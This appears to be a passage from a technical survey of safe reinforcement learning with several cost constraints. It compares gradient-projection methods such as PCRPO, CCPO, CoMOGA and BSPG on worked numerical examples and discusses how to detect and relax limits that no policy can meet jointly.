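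GradS also needs more computation as the number of costs grows. An ordinary Lagrangian method can add up the weighted costs and compute one gradient of the total, but GradS must compute a separate gradient for every cost, even though it uses only one. Comparing the gradients of 16 costs in pairs takes another 120 inner products. Yao and colleagues list this extra computation as the method's main limitation.

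### Later work with several costs

Yao and colleagues suggested offline learning for future work. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) compares offline methods using the same two- and three-cost designs and the same normalised cost. Its main comparison omits GradS, but its results support the claim that a third, conflicting cost makes these tasks much harder. Three offline methods with ordinary Lagrange multipliers had normalised costs between 0.97 and 1.25 on the two-cost Circle tasks, and between 1.57 and 2.88 on the three-cost ones. POCE, the offline switching method, exceeded the limit on all five Circle tasks.

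CORMA stayed within the limits on all ten tasks Ni and colleagues tested, with normalised costs from 0.89 to 0.98. It trains one small network per cost to predict how much reward the agent can expect within that cost's remaining budget. Another network sets the weight of each prediction, and CORMA combines the predictions into a single reward target for choosing actions. It therefore accounts for all the costs through the reward target instead of combining their gradients. This result doesn't show how GradS would compare, since GradS learns by interacting with its environment.

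Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, merge the constraints before computing any gradient. If $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the amounts by which a state violates $m$ constraints (zero for those it satisfies), their method, CCPO, combines them into

$$H_{\text{total}}=\frac1\vartheta\log\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{\vartheta v_i}}{m+1}.$$

The parameter $\vartheta$ controls how strongly the largest violation dominates. The total never exceeds the largest $v_i$, so duplicating a constraint has a limited effect. With $\vartheta=1$ and a violation of 1, ten copies of a constraint raise the total from 0.62 to 0.94, while a plain sum would rise from 1 to 10. CCPO therefore reduces the influence of redundant constraints without randomly dropping any.

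Merging leaves only one safety gradient, so the policy update only has to reconcile that gradient with the reward's. Constraints can still conflict, because a fall in one violation can hide a rise in another. Hao and colleagues compared CCPO with seven other constrained methods on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but did not include GradS.

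## Projecting reward and cost gradients against each other: PCRPO and its successors

GradS checks for conflict only among the cost gradients. But an update also has to raise the reward, and the reward gradient can conflict with a cost gradient. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this conflict by projecting the two gradients against each other. They took the idea from multi-task learning, which has several rules for combining gradients.

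### Three rules from multi-task learning

Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA, 2012) uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. It steps along $-p$, where

$$p=\sum_kw_kb_k,\qquad w=\arg\min_{w\ge0,\;\sum_kw_k=1}\Big\lVert\sum_kw_kb_k\Big\rVert^2 .$$

This is the point of the convex hull closest to zero, so each loss falls at a rate of at least $\lVert p\rVert^2$ to first order, as shown earlier. MGDA stops only when $p=0$, where no small change can lower every loss.

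PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), works on pairs. It compares each gradient with the others in random order. Whenever the current version of $b_i$ has a negative inner product with another gradient $b_j$, PCGrad removes the opposing part:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i-\frac{b_i^{\top}b_j}{\lVert b_j\rVert^2}\,b_j .$$

It then adds up the results and steps against the sum. For the two costs in the numerical example, the projections are

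$$(1,0)+0.6\,(-0.6,0.8)=(0.64,0.48),\qquad(-0.6,0.8)+0.6\,(1,0)=(0,0.8).$$

The update direction is therefore $(-0.64,-1.28)$, which lowers both costs by 0.64 per unit of step size. With two gradients, each projected gradient leaves the other cost unchanged to first order, so cost $k$ falls at a rate of $\lVert b_k\rVert^2\sin^2\varphi$. For two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad provably converges to either the minimum of their sum or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed.

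With three gradients, a later projection can undo an earlier one. For the three gradients at 120 degrees, projecting $b_1$ against $b_2$ and then $b_3$ gives $(0.375,-0.217)$, which conflicts with $b_2$ again. PCGrad chooses the projection orders at random, and in a quarter of the updates the three projected gradients cancel. In the others, the update raises one cost as much as it lowers another. The result is almost the same if each gradient has a third component of 0.01, even though $(0,0,-1)$ would then lower all three costs.

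CAGrad, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-Task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), stays close to the average gradient $b_0$. It steps against the vector $v$ that solves

$$\max_v\;\min_k\;b_k^{\top}v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert v-b_0\rVert\le c\,\lVert b_0\rVert .$$

The designer chooses $c$. With $c=0$, CAGrad follows the average gradient, and as $c$ grows, it approaches MGDA. For $c$ below 1 and suitable step sizes, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, but it does not guarantee that every loss falls at every step.

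In the numerical example, all three rules give the same direction as adding the cost gradients. They differ when the gradients have different lengths. The table shows the effect of measuring cost 2 in units one tenth the size. Every step is scaled to a length of 0.1, and both changes are given in the original units.

| Rule | Change in cost 1 | Change in cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.053 | -0.100 |
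| MGDA | -0.075 | -0.008 |
| PCGrad | -0.008 | -0.075 |
| CAGrad with $c=0.5$ | +0.004 | -0.082 |

MGDA favours the cost with the shorter gradient, because it lowers both costs by the same measured amount. PCGrad favours the cost with the longer gradient, though with only two costs it never raises either to first order. None of the three rules uses the limits, so they keep lowering a cost that is already well within its limit. A safe learning method has to add a rule for when to use each gradient.

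### Soft switching in PCRPO

Gu and colleagues call their method projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO). It modifies CRPO, whose updates serve either the reward or one cost. PCRPO adds a band around each limit, from $d+h^-$ to $d+h^+$, with $h^-\le0\le h^+$:

- If the cost is above the band, PCRPO only lowers the cost.
- If the cost is inside the band, PCRPO combines the reward and cost gradients.
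- If the cost is below the band, PCRPO only raises the reward.

If the reward and the cost conflict ($g^{\top}b>0$), the combined update projects both gradients and averages them:

$$x=\tfrac12\big(g^+-b^+\big),\qquad g^+=g-\frac{g^{\top}b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b,\qquad b^+=b-\frac{g^{\top}b}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g .$$

Otherwise it uses the plain average $\tfrac12(g-b)$. Either way, a small enough step raises the reward and lowers the cost, unless the two goals are exactly opposed.

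The band can also be open on one side. With $h^+=\infty$ and $h^-=0$, PCRPO keeps pursuing reward however badly the policy breaks the limit. With $h^+=0$ and $h^-=-\infty$, it keeps lowering the cost even when the policy is well within the limit. (The main text of the paper describes these two cases the wrong way round, but its algorithm follows the rules above.)

Since every combined update lowers the cost to first order, the policy should leave the band through the bottom. Steps that only raise the reward then tend to push the cost back up. The cost should therefore settle near the lower edge of the band, which is below the limit unless $h^-=0$. This seems to match an experiment on a walking robot with a cost limit of 40. With a fixed band of 20 on either side, the cost settled at the band's boundary. When the band gradually shrank to zero, the cost settled at the limit.

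### Why repairing pairs is not enough

Suppose both costs in the numerical example are inside their bands, and PCRPO pairs the reward with cost 1. The projections give $g^+=(0,0.6)$ and $-b_1^+=(-0.36,0.48)$, and their average is

$$x=(-0.18,\,0.54).$$

Per unit of step size, the reward rises by 0.18 and cost 1 falls by 0.18, but cost 2, which was not used in the calculation, rises by 0.54.

Pairing the reward with cost 2 doesn't help. These two gradients are at right angles, so PCRPO averages them without projection and gets $(0.7,-0.1)$. The reward rises by 0.5 and cost 2 falls by 0.5, but cost 1 rises by 0.7.

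A better way to combine pairs would not solve this, because in this example any step that lowers both costs also lowers the reward. Each pair of goals is compatible, since one direction raises the reward and lowers cost 1, another raises the reward and lowers cost 2, and PCGrad's direction lowers both costs. The same was true of the three gradients at 120 degrees, which were compatible in pairs but not all together. When both limits are broken, the update has to give up some reward to lower both costs.

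PCRPO allows for several costs, but it combines the reward with only one of them at a time and doesn't specify which to choose when several are inside their bands. If any cost is above its band, PCRPO picks one such cost and lowers it, as CRPO does.

Suppose each band extends 0.1 above its limit. A combined step of length 0.1 for cost 1 leaves cost 1 over its limit by 0.018 and cost 2 by 0.145. Cost 2 is now above its band, so the next update lowers it alone, which leaves cost 1 over by 0.078 and cost 2 by 0.045. Over the two updates, the total excess grows from 0.10 to 0.123 and the reward rises by 0.03. SDAC repairs both violations in two updates but lowers the reward by 0.10.

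### What PCRPO's theorems and tests cover

Gu and colleagues state that PCRPO improves performance at every step and converges to the optimum. Their theorems concern the sum $f=J-J_C$, the return minus the cost, for a single cost. If the gradient of $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, then a projected update satisfies

$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f(\theta_t)\;\ge\;\frac{\eta\sin^2\psi}{8}\Big(3\lVert g\rVert^2+3\lVert b\rVert^2+2\cos\psi\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\Big),$$

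where $\psi$ is the angle between $g$ and $-b$. The right-hand side is positive unless the two directions are exactly opposed. But the sum can improve while one of its parts gets worse. At the largest permitted step size, a reward gradient twice as long as the cost gradient may move the policy so far that curvature makes the cost rise, if the cost itself is as curved as the sum.

The bound also does not involve the limit $d$, so it cannot guarantee that the final policy is feasible. It does not cover updates outside the band, which may lower $f$. Even if $f$ rose at every step, training could still converge to something other than the constrained optimum. The theorems support only the claim that, under a combined update, conflict between the two gradients does not stop their sum from improving.

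The practical version adds another complication, because it combines natural gradients, $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. If we apply the printed projection formulas to these vectors, the projected reward step is at right angles to $H^{-1}b$, but leaving the cost unchanged would require it to be at right angles to $b$. Using the reward gradient and cost 1 from the numerical example with the matrix from the earlier discussion of natural gradients,

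$$H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},$$

the averaged update is about $(-0.095,0.109)$. It lowers the cost by 0.095, but it also lowers the reward by 0.010. Using $H$ in the inner products would restore the property that neither projected gradient affects the other quantity to first order.

Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with CRPO on a walking robot and on a humanoid learning to stand up, and with PCPO and two other methods on tasks with a speed limit. In their training curves, PCRPO achieved higher reward and controlled cost better than CRPO. On the speed-limited hopper, PCRPO achieved the most reward and met the limit, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CUP, another projection method, had trouble meeting it.

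All of these tasks had one cost, so they do not test the problem with pairs. On the walking and standing tasks, the algorithms ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so the results provide little evidence about safety early in training. The designer also has to choose the band. Gu and colleagues used bands from 0.04 on either side of a limit of 0.08 to 300 on either side of a limit of 1,200.

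In an ablation, PCRPO did better than a variant that Gu and colleagues based on PCGrad, which they describe as projecting the cost gradient but leaving the reward gradient unchanged. On the numerical example, this would give $(0.22,0.54)$, which raises cost 1 by 0.22. But PCGrad as published projects both gradients, so with one reward and one cost it gives the same direction as PCRPO's combined update. The ablation therefore supports projecting both gradients, but it doesn't show an improvement over PCGrad.

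### CoMOGA: turning objectives into constraints

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoMOGA, which handles all the gradients in one calculation, using a quadratic program similar to SDAC's. It is designed for agents with several rewards as well as several costs, such as a robot that should follow speed commands and save energy.

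For a single reward with gradient $g_i$, the largest gain that a trust region of radius $\epsilon$ allows is

$$e_i=\epsilon\sqrt{g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i},$$

to first order. Maximising the reward inside the trust region therefore gives the same step as finding the shortest step that gains $e_i$. This turns a reward into a constraint. With several rewards, the user gives each one a preference $\omega_i$ between 0 and 1, and CoMOGA solves

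$$\min_x\;x^{\top}Hx\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top}x\ge\omega_ie_i\;\text{ for all }i,\qquad c_k+b_k^{\top}x\le0\;\text{ for all }k .$$

It then shortens any solution that lies outside the trust region. To first order, no reward decreases, because every required gain is at least zero.

If the current policy breaks any limit, CoMOGA drops the reward constraints and keeps all the cost constraints. In the numerical example, the solution is $(-0.05,-0.10)$, which after clipping gives the same first step as SDAC. The second update brings both costs to their limits. But CoMOGA's recovery program lacks SDAC's slack and truncation, so a badly violated cost can dominate the step.

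If the program has no solution, CoMOGA leaves the policy unchanged. This is safe when the policy is feasible, but it can stall training. Suppose the numerical example starts at $(-0.10,-0.20)$, with one reward and a preference of 1. The trust region has a radius of 0.1, so CoMOGA requires a gain of 0.10, which is just possible within the limits. After clipping, the first update gains 0.089. The best feasible policy is now only 0.011 better, but CoMOGA still requires a gain of 0.10, so the program has no solution and the policy stops changing.

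Shrinking the trust region lowers the required gain and lets the policy move again. Kim and colleagues prove that a modified version of CoMOGA with a shrinking trust region converges to a feasible policy that no other feasible policy dominates, assuming finitely many states and actions and Slater's condition.

CoMOGA trains a single network for all preferences, with the preference as an input. It first computes an updated policy for each of several sampled preferences, then trains the network to imitate those policies. Imitation errors could cause the network to exceed a limit even if every updated policy met it.

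Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on simulated two- and four-legged robots with SDAC's three limits and two rewards, one for following commands and one for saving energy. They measured the hypervolume, which is larger when the learned policies offer better combinations of rewards. CoMOGA had the largest hypervolume on both robots and met all three limits. It did the same on four navigation tasks with one or two limits, where two of the three comparison methods broke a limit on at least one task.

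An ablation that combined CAGrad with Lagrange multipliers broke the height limit on the four-legged robot. On the two-legged robot, it met every limit but had a much smaller hypervolume. Avoiding conflict among the rewards was therefore not enough, although the ablation changed both the gradient rule and the handling of costs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that never letting a reward fall may restrict CoMOGA to a narrow range of trade-offs, since an agent sometimes has to give up speed before it can find a gait that saves energy.

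*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and co-authors, *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, May 2025) handles several rewards differently. While the limits hold, it combines the rewards' natural gradients to reduce conflict between them. When the policy breaks a limit, the update reduces that violation instead, much as CRPO does. Because the method corrects one cost violation at a time, conflicting costs can still cause the detours that CRPO takes. Its guarantees on convergence and constraint violation cover problems with finitely many states and actions.

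### CAPO and BSPG: how much of the budget to use

Two methods from 2026 look more closely at the reward step of a policy with a single cost. Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, check in advance whether that step would raise the cost. While the limit holds, CAPO estimates the change in cost as

$$b^{\top}g+\tfrac12\,g^{\top}Mg,$$

where $M$ is the cost's matrix of second derivatives. If the estimate is positive, CAPO multiplies the step by

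$$\min\Big(1,\;-\frac{2\,b^{\top}g}{g^{\top}Mg}\Big),$$

which makes the estimated change zero if the curvature $g^{\top}Mg$ is positive. If the curvature is negative, the multiplier is 1, so CAPO takes the full step even though the estimate predicts a rise in cost. If the limit is already broken, CAPO only lowers the cost.

The rescaling works well when the reward step lowers the cost at first but would raise it if continued. CAPO then shortens the step. But in the more common kind of conflict, $b^{\top}g$ is positive. If the curvature $g^{\top}Mg$ is also positive, the multiplier is negative and the policy moves backwards along the reward gradient. For example, with $b^{\top}g=0.8$ and a curvature of 2, the multiplier is $-0.8$. CAPO is also designed to prevent any increase in cost, even when the policy is far below the limit.

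Liu and colleagues compared CAPO only with CPO on one navigation task with a cost limit of 25. CAPO exceeded the limit less often but earned less reward. CPO kept exceeding the limit even after training had stabilised. One would expect lower reward from a rule that leaves some of the allowed cost unused.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to use all of that room. They prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained reward breaks the limit, then every best feasible policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. If a policy's cost were below the limit, mixing in a small share of an unconstrained optimum would increase its reward while keeping it feasible.

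Their method, BSPG, has one component that moves along the current cost level and another that moves towards the limit:

$$x=\Big(g-\frac{g^{\top}b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b\Big)-\eta\,c\,\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert},$$

where $c$ is the excess and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull. The first component is PCRPO's $g^+$, and it raises the reward without changing the cost to first order. The second lowers the cost if $c$ is positive and raises it if $c$ is negative. The whole update is also a Lagrangian step with the multiplier

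$$\lambda=\frac{g^{\top}b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}+\frac{\eta\,c}{\lVert b\rVert},$$

which BSPG recalculates at every update instead of accumulating past violations. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, it can be negative.

With exact gradients, suitable step sizes and a cost gradient that never comes close to zero, the excess converges to zero. The average squared excess over $T$ updates shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so in the worst case, reducing the typical excess to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many updates. The policy may approach the limit from above, so the theorem does not guarantee safety during training.

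Fan and colleagues tested BSPG against CRPO and ESPO on one navigation task. BSPG earned the most reward and kept its cost closest to the limit, while the other two methods' costs stayed well below it. They present only training curves and note that the result does not establish a general ranking.

BSPG would be hard to extend to several costs. In the numerical example, with $\eta=1$ and cost 1 over its limit by 0.05, the update for cost 1 is $(-0.05,0.6)$, which raises cost 2 by 0.51. A better version would project the reward gradient against all the relevant costs together, but it would have to determine which limits matter, because the best feasible policy often stays below some of them. For example, a robot with a generous energy limit may not need all the energy it is allowed, and pulling it towards that limit could waste energy without increasing reward.

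### CCPO: a cone between reward and risk

CCPO, the method of Hao and colleagues that merges violations before computing a gradient, combines several constraints with a projection like PCRPO's. It first converts the merged violation $H_{\text{total}}$ in each state into an unsafety score between 0 and 1:

$$u(s)=1-e^{-\varpi H_{\text{total}}(s)},$$

where $\varpi$ controls how fast the score rises. It then adds up the scores along the agent's path:

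$$F^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tw_t\,u(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad w_0=1,\quad w_{t+1}=w_t\,\big(1-u(s_t)\big).$$

The weights $w_t$ fall after each violation, so the total never exceeds 1. If $u$ were 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, only the first violation would count. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a fixed path, a first violation after 10 steps would give a risk of 0.90, and one after 100 steps would give 0.37. The risk is zero only if the policy never breaks a constraint, so CCPO's goal is stricter than a limit on an expected total.

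A neural network learns $F^{\pi}$, which gives a direction $q$ that lowers the average risk. If $q$ conflicts with the reward gradient $g$, CCPO projects each against the other, as PCRPO does. The projected vectors $g^+$ and $q^+$ are the edges of a cone, and any direction strictly inside it improves both quantities to first order. CCPO chooses

$$x=\frac{\lVert q\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert+\lVert q\rVert}\,g^++\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert+\lVert q\rVert}\,q^+ .$$

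These weights make the two contributions equally long, so a large gradient does not dominate a small one. If the gradients are almost exactly opposed, CCPO drops the reward term and follows $q$. It does not solve linearised constraints, so its updates cannot be infeasible in the usual sense. But it has no general recovery step, and most of its updates still aim to increase reward however unsafe the policy is.

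Hao and colleagues prove that a conflicting update raises the return and lowers the risk if the step size is below both $1/(2L_J)$ and $1/(2L_F)$, where $L_J$ and $L_F$ are the Lipschitz constants of the two gradients. To see why, let $a$ and $q_0$ be the lengths of $g$ and $q$, and $\psi$ the angle between them. The update has length at most $2aq_0\sin\psi/(a+q_0)$, and the return rises at a rate of $a^2q_0\sin^2\psi/(a+q_0)$. Curvature can't cancel this gain for any step size up to

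$$\frac{2\,g^{\top}x}{L_J\lVert x\rVert^2}\;\ge\;\frac{a+q_0}{2L_Jq_0}\;>\;\frac{1}{2L_J}.$$

The angle has dropped out, and exchanging the roles of $g$ and $q$ gives the bound for the risk.

This is stronger than PCRPO's theorem, which covers only the sum. With PCRPO's equal weights, unlike CCPO's, the guaranteed step size would depend on the relative lengths of the gradients. If the reward gradient were a tenth as long as the risk gradient and nearly opposed to it, CCPO's weights would let the policy move 5.5 times as far as equal weights would before curvature could cancel the gain in reward.

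The proof assumes exact gradients, and the setting is deterministic, meaning each action always has the same result in a given state. CCPO also provably gets close to the lowest achievable risk in finitely many updates, provided the risk gradient stays large whenever the risk is above that minimum. This condition is doubtful for neural networks. Even if it holds, the lowest achievable risk may not be zero.

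On an emergency-braking task with one constraint, CCPO stopped in time from all 15 test states after 1,600 updates. Its cost averaged 1.05% above the calculated optimum, compared with 39.44% for CPO, which also stopped in time. Three other methods failed from at least one state. The next table shows the share of episodes with a violation and the return on four navigation tasks, averaged over five seeds.

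| Task | CCPO | PCRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9% / 23.7 | 42.8% / 22.0 | 50.2% / 22.4 |
| CarGoal | 0.5% / 28.6 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 46.9% / 12.7 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3% / 25.1 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 4.8% / 25.7 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5% / 13.9 | 6.6% / 15.2 | 26.1% / 17.7 |

CCPO had fewer violations than PCRPO on every task and more reward on three of them. However, the measure favors CCPO, because PCRPO and CPO try to keep an average cost under a limit, and a policy can meet that limit while breaking a constraint in many episodes. CCPO also differs from PCRPO in its risk signal and its weights, so these results do not show how much the cone contributes.

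### What a merged signal hides

CCPO's theorem guarantees that the merged risk falls, but the guarantee does not cover each constraint separately. Suppose a merged signal gives the two costs in the numerical example equal weight, as CCPO's formula does when two violations are the same size. The direction that lowers the merged signal fastest is then $(-0.45,-0.89)$. Projecting it against the reward gradient and averaging gives $(0.33,-0.28)$. The reward rises by 0.10 and the sum of the costs falls by 0.09, so both quantities the method tracks improve. But cost 1, already over its limit, rises by 0.33, while cost 2 falls by 0.42.

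The parameter $\vartheta$ in CCPO's merging formula determines which trades between violations count as improvements. Suppose a policy could replace two violations of 0.5 with a single violation of 0.8. With $\vartheta=1$, the merged violation falls from 0.36 to 0.34, so the change counts as slightly safer. With $\vartheta=10$, it rises from 0.46 to 0.69. A large value protects better against one severe violation but gives less weight to smaller violations in the same state.

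The units matter as well. If one constraint is in metres and another in degrees, the designer has to decide how many degrees of tilt are as bad as a metre of intrusion into a forbidden area. Dividing each violation by a tolerable amount makes this choice explicit. Keeping the limits separate avoids the choice, as long as some policy can meet them all.

A merged score also makes failures harder to diagnose. A risk of 0.3 might come from a robot that often tilts too far, one that occasionally hits a wall, or one that does a little of both. The designer can record each violation separately to identify the constraint responsible, but the policy update still uses only the total. CCPO's learning signal weakens as violations grow, because the differences in risk between actions are multiplied by $\gamma(1-u(s))$. Hao and colleagues note that the signal is therefore more useful for avoiding violations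 than for recovering from them.

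## When no policy can meet every limit

Training cannot satisfy limits that are jointly infeasible. The designer has to find out that the limits are incompatible and then decide which to relax, and by how much.

### Two limits that exclude each other

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two gaits on each trip. With the slow gait it arrives 10 minutes late and uses 2 units of energy. With the fast gait it arrives on time but uses 6 units. The limits are 4 minutes for average lateness and 3 units for average energy. The robot can meet the lateness limit by always using the fast gait, or the energy limit by always using the slow one. If it uses the fast gait on a fraction $p$ of its trips, the excesses are

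$$e_1=10(1-p)-4=6-10p,\qquad e_2=2+4p-3=4p-1 .$$

The lateness limit requires $p\ge0.6$ and the energy limit requires $p\le0.25$, so no mixture of gaits meets both.

A weighted sum of the excesses gives a proof that also works when there are too many policies to check:

$$2e_1+5e_2=12-20p+20p-5=7\quad\text{for every }p .$$

If both limits held, neither excess would be positive and the sum could not be 7. In a finite CMDP the achievable costs form a convex set, so the limits are jointly infeasible exactly when some non-negative weights $w_k$ satisfy

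$$\min_\pi\sum_kw_kJ_{C_k}(\pi)\;>\;\sum_kw_kd_k .$$

With weights of 2 and 5, either gait has a weighted cost of 30, while the limits allow only $2\cdot4+5\cdot3=23$.

*Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of proof for controllers that choose an input $u$ under linear constraints $A^{\top}u\le B$. By Farkas' lemma, either some $u$ satisfies the constraints, or there are weights $\lambda\ge0$ with $A\lambda=0$ and $B^{\top}\lambda<0$, but never both.

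We can also use the weights to find how far the limits have to move. The weights are $2/7$ and $5/7$ when scaled to add up to 1, and the weighted average of the excesses is always exactly 1, so at least one excess must be 1 or more. Using each gait half the time keeps the largest excess to 1, with an average lateness of 5 minutes and an average energy use of 4 units.

### Finding the smallest relaxation

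Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that either solves a CMDP or finds the smallest shift of the constraints that makes it solvable. The algorithm requires finite sets of states and actions, and known transition probabilities. It also handles nonlinear convex constraints, such as a requirement to stay close to an expert's behaviour.

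The algorithm describes a policy by a vector $y$ of visit frequencies, with one entry for each state and action. Let $\mathcal D$ be the set of frequencies that some policy can produce, and $\mathcal C$ the set of vectors that satisfy the constraints. If $r$ lists the rewards, each iteration computes

$$y_t=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal D}\Big(r^{\top}y-\frac1{2\sigma}\lVert y-w_t\rVert^2\Big),\qquad z_t=P_{\mathcal C}(2y_t-w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+z_t-y_t .$$

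The step for $y_t$ solves an ordinary decision problem without limits, plus a penalty for moving away from $w_t$. The step for $z_t$ projects onto the constraints without accounting for what the agent can do. The vector $w_t$ accumulates the gap between the two results, and $\sigma$ sets the weight of the reward. This is the Douglas–Rachford method, which is equivalent to the ADMM scheme that FCPO uses.

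If the limits are compatible, $y_t$ and $z_t$ converge to the same point, which is a best feasible policy. If they are not, $w_t$ keeps moving forever, but its steps settle down:

$$w_t-w_{t+1}=y_t-z_t\;\to\;v,$$

where $v$ is the shortest vector that leads from $\mathcal C$ to $\mathcal D$. Shifting $\mathcal C$ by $v$ makes the constraints attainable, and no shorter shift does. For linear limits, $y_t$ also converges to the highest-reward policy within the shifted limits. (The paper prints the shifted set as $\mathcal C-v$, but its proof uses $\mathcal C+v$.)

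In the delivery example, let the entries of $y$ be the shares of slow and fast trips, and suppose both gaits earn the same reward. Starting from $w_0=(0,0)$, the algorithm first proposes $(0.5,0.5)$. From the next iteration on, it proposes $(0.517,0.483)$, which gives an average lateness of 5.17 minutes and an average energy use of 3.93 units. The closest point that satisfies the limits is $(0.4,0.367)$, which no policy can produce because its entries do not add up to one. The shift is therefore $v=(0.117,0.117)$.

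The shift also contains the proof of incompatibility. Grontas and colleagues show that $v$ defines a plane with $\mathcal C$ on one side and $\mathcal D$ on the other. With linear limits, $v$ is a non-negative combination of the cost vectors, here

$$v=0.0078\,(10,0)+0.0194\,(2,6),$$

and these weights have the ratio 2 to 5, as in the proof above.

In practice the algorithm has to stop after finitely many iterations, so Grontas and colleagues declare a problem infeasible when $y_t$ has almost stopped changing but still breaks a constraint. They do not use the steps of $w_t$ as a test because those steps can stay at a different value for a while before reaching their limit.

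One test of this approach used a grid of 625 cells with 45 obstacles, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. One limit encouraged the agent to reach its destination, and another capped its discounted rate of collisions. When the collision limit was too strict, the resulting policy mostly just avoided the obstacles. Tightening the destination limit as well produced a policy that seemed to choose at random between two plans, one that reached the destination by a path that wasn't safe enough and one that wandered around an empty part of the grid. The policy mathematically closest to meeting the limits can therefore be one that no designer would want.

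The method also scales well for problems of this type. With 5,000 states, 10 actions, 10 linear constraints and many possible transitions, it took 10.6 seconds and the commercial solver Gurobi took 757 seconds, but the method's solution was about 3% worse.

### Slow learning and impossibility look alike

Proving that limits are incompatible requires a lower bound on the weighted cost of every policy. If the model is known and finite, a linear program can compute the minimum weighted cost, which provides this bound. Training a neural network produces one policy at a time, and each policy gives only an upper bound on the minimum. Training can therefore prove that the limits are attainable, by finding a policy that meets them, but it can't prove that they are incompatible.

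Suppose the delivery robot could also trot, arriving 3 minutes late and using 2.5 units of energy. Trotting meets both limits, and its weighted cost is 18.5, below 23. But a robot that has not yet discovered how to trot will have the same training record as one that cannot trot.

Yang and colleagues attribute infeasibility to policies that need more training and to badly designed constraints. They note that a policy can usually stay safe from only a few states at first, and that this set grows during training. The current policy's failure to meet every limit is therefore only weak evidence that no policy can.

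Growing Lagrange multipliers do not prove that the limits are impossible to meet, because multipliers can also become very large when the limits can be met with little room to spare. Rousseas and colleagues raise this objection to their own earlier test for controllers, which looked for unbounded multipliers and had no clear cutoff.

The designer can still use the multipliers to choose a test. With exact policy updates, the energy multiplier in the delivery example would end up 2.5 times as large as the lateness multiplier, which gives the weights of 5 for energy and 2 for lateness. The designer could then train a new policy to minimise only the weighted cost, ignoring reward. If the result falls below 23, the designer cannot use these weights to prove that the limits are incompatible. If it stays near 30 over many runs, the limits are probably incompatible, although training may have failed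 to find a policy with a lower cost.

### Relaxing limits at a price

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the limits part of what the algorithm optimises. The designer chooses a price function $h$, which is convex and increases with the relaxation, and the algorithm solves

$$\max_{\pi,\;\xi\ge0}\;J(\pi)-h(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k+\xi_k\;\text{ for all }k .$$

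This problem always has a solution, because the relaxations $\xi_k$ can be as large as necessary. At the optimum, every relaxed limit satisfies

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial\xi_k}=\lambda_k,$$

so relaxing it slightly more would cost exactly as much as the extra reward is worth. With a quadratic price $h(\xi)=\tfrac12\sum_ka_k\xi_k^2$, the multiplier is $\lambda_k=a_k\xi_k$. It stays finite even if the original limits are incompatible. Ding and colleagues give two algorithms with bounds on how fast the reward and the violations approach their optimal values.

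In the delivery example, suppose again that both gaits earn the same reward. With equal quadratic penalties on lateness and energy use, the robot uses the fast gait on 55% of its trips, averaging 4.48 minutes late and 4.21 units of energy. If the energy penalty is four times as high, that share falls to 46%, average lateness rises to 5.37 minutes, and average energy use falls to 3.85 units.

A quadratic penalty on relaxation can also relax limits that the policy could have met. In the earlier numerical example with two constraints, the optimal multipliers are 1.25 and 0.75. With $a_1=a_2=10$, the solution exceeds the limits by 0.125 and 0.075, even though a policy can meet both. The penalty for a very small relaxation is close to zero, so some relaxation is always worthwhile when a limit holds back the reward.

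A steep enough linear penalty, like FCPO's, avoids this, but its outcome shifts more abruptly when limits are incompatible. With equal penalty weights, the delivery robot meets the lateness limit exactly and uses 4.4 units of energy. If we measure energy in units one tenth the size and keep the same penalty weights, the robot meets the energy limit exactly and is 7.5 minutes late.

### Budgets that change during training

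Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, relax the limits only temporarily. They want to keep training from getting stuck at a policy that is safe but earns little reward. Their method, ACPO, starts with a loose cost budget and repeats these steps:

1. Maximise the reward within the current budget.
2. Minimise the cost without letting the reward fall below the level just reached, and make the resulting cost the new budget.
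3. If the budget and the reward stop changing before the budget reaches the desired limit, move the budget part of the way towards that limit. If the budget was too loose, also move the policy to the nearest one that meets the new budget.

With several costs, step 2 minimises the sum of all costs that exceed their desired limits.

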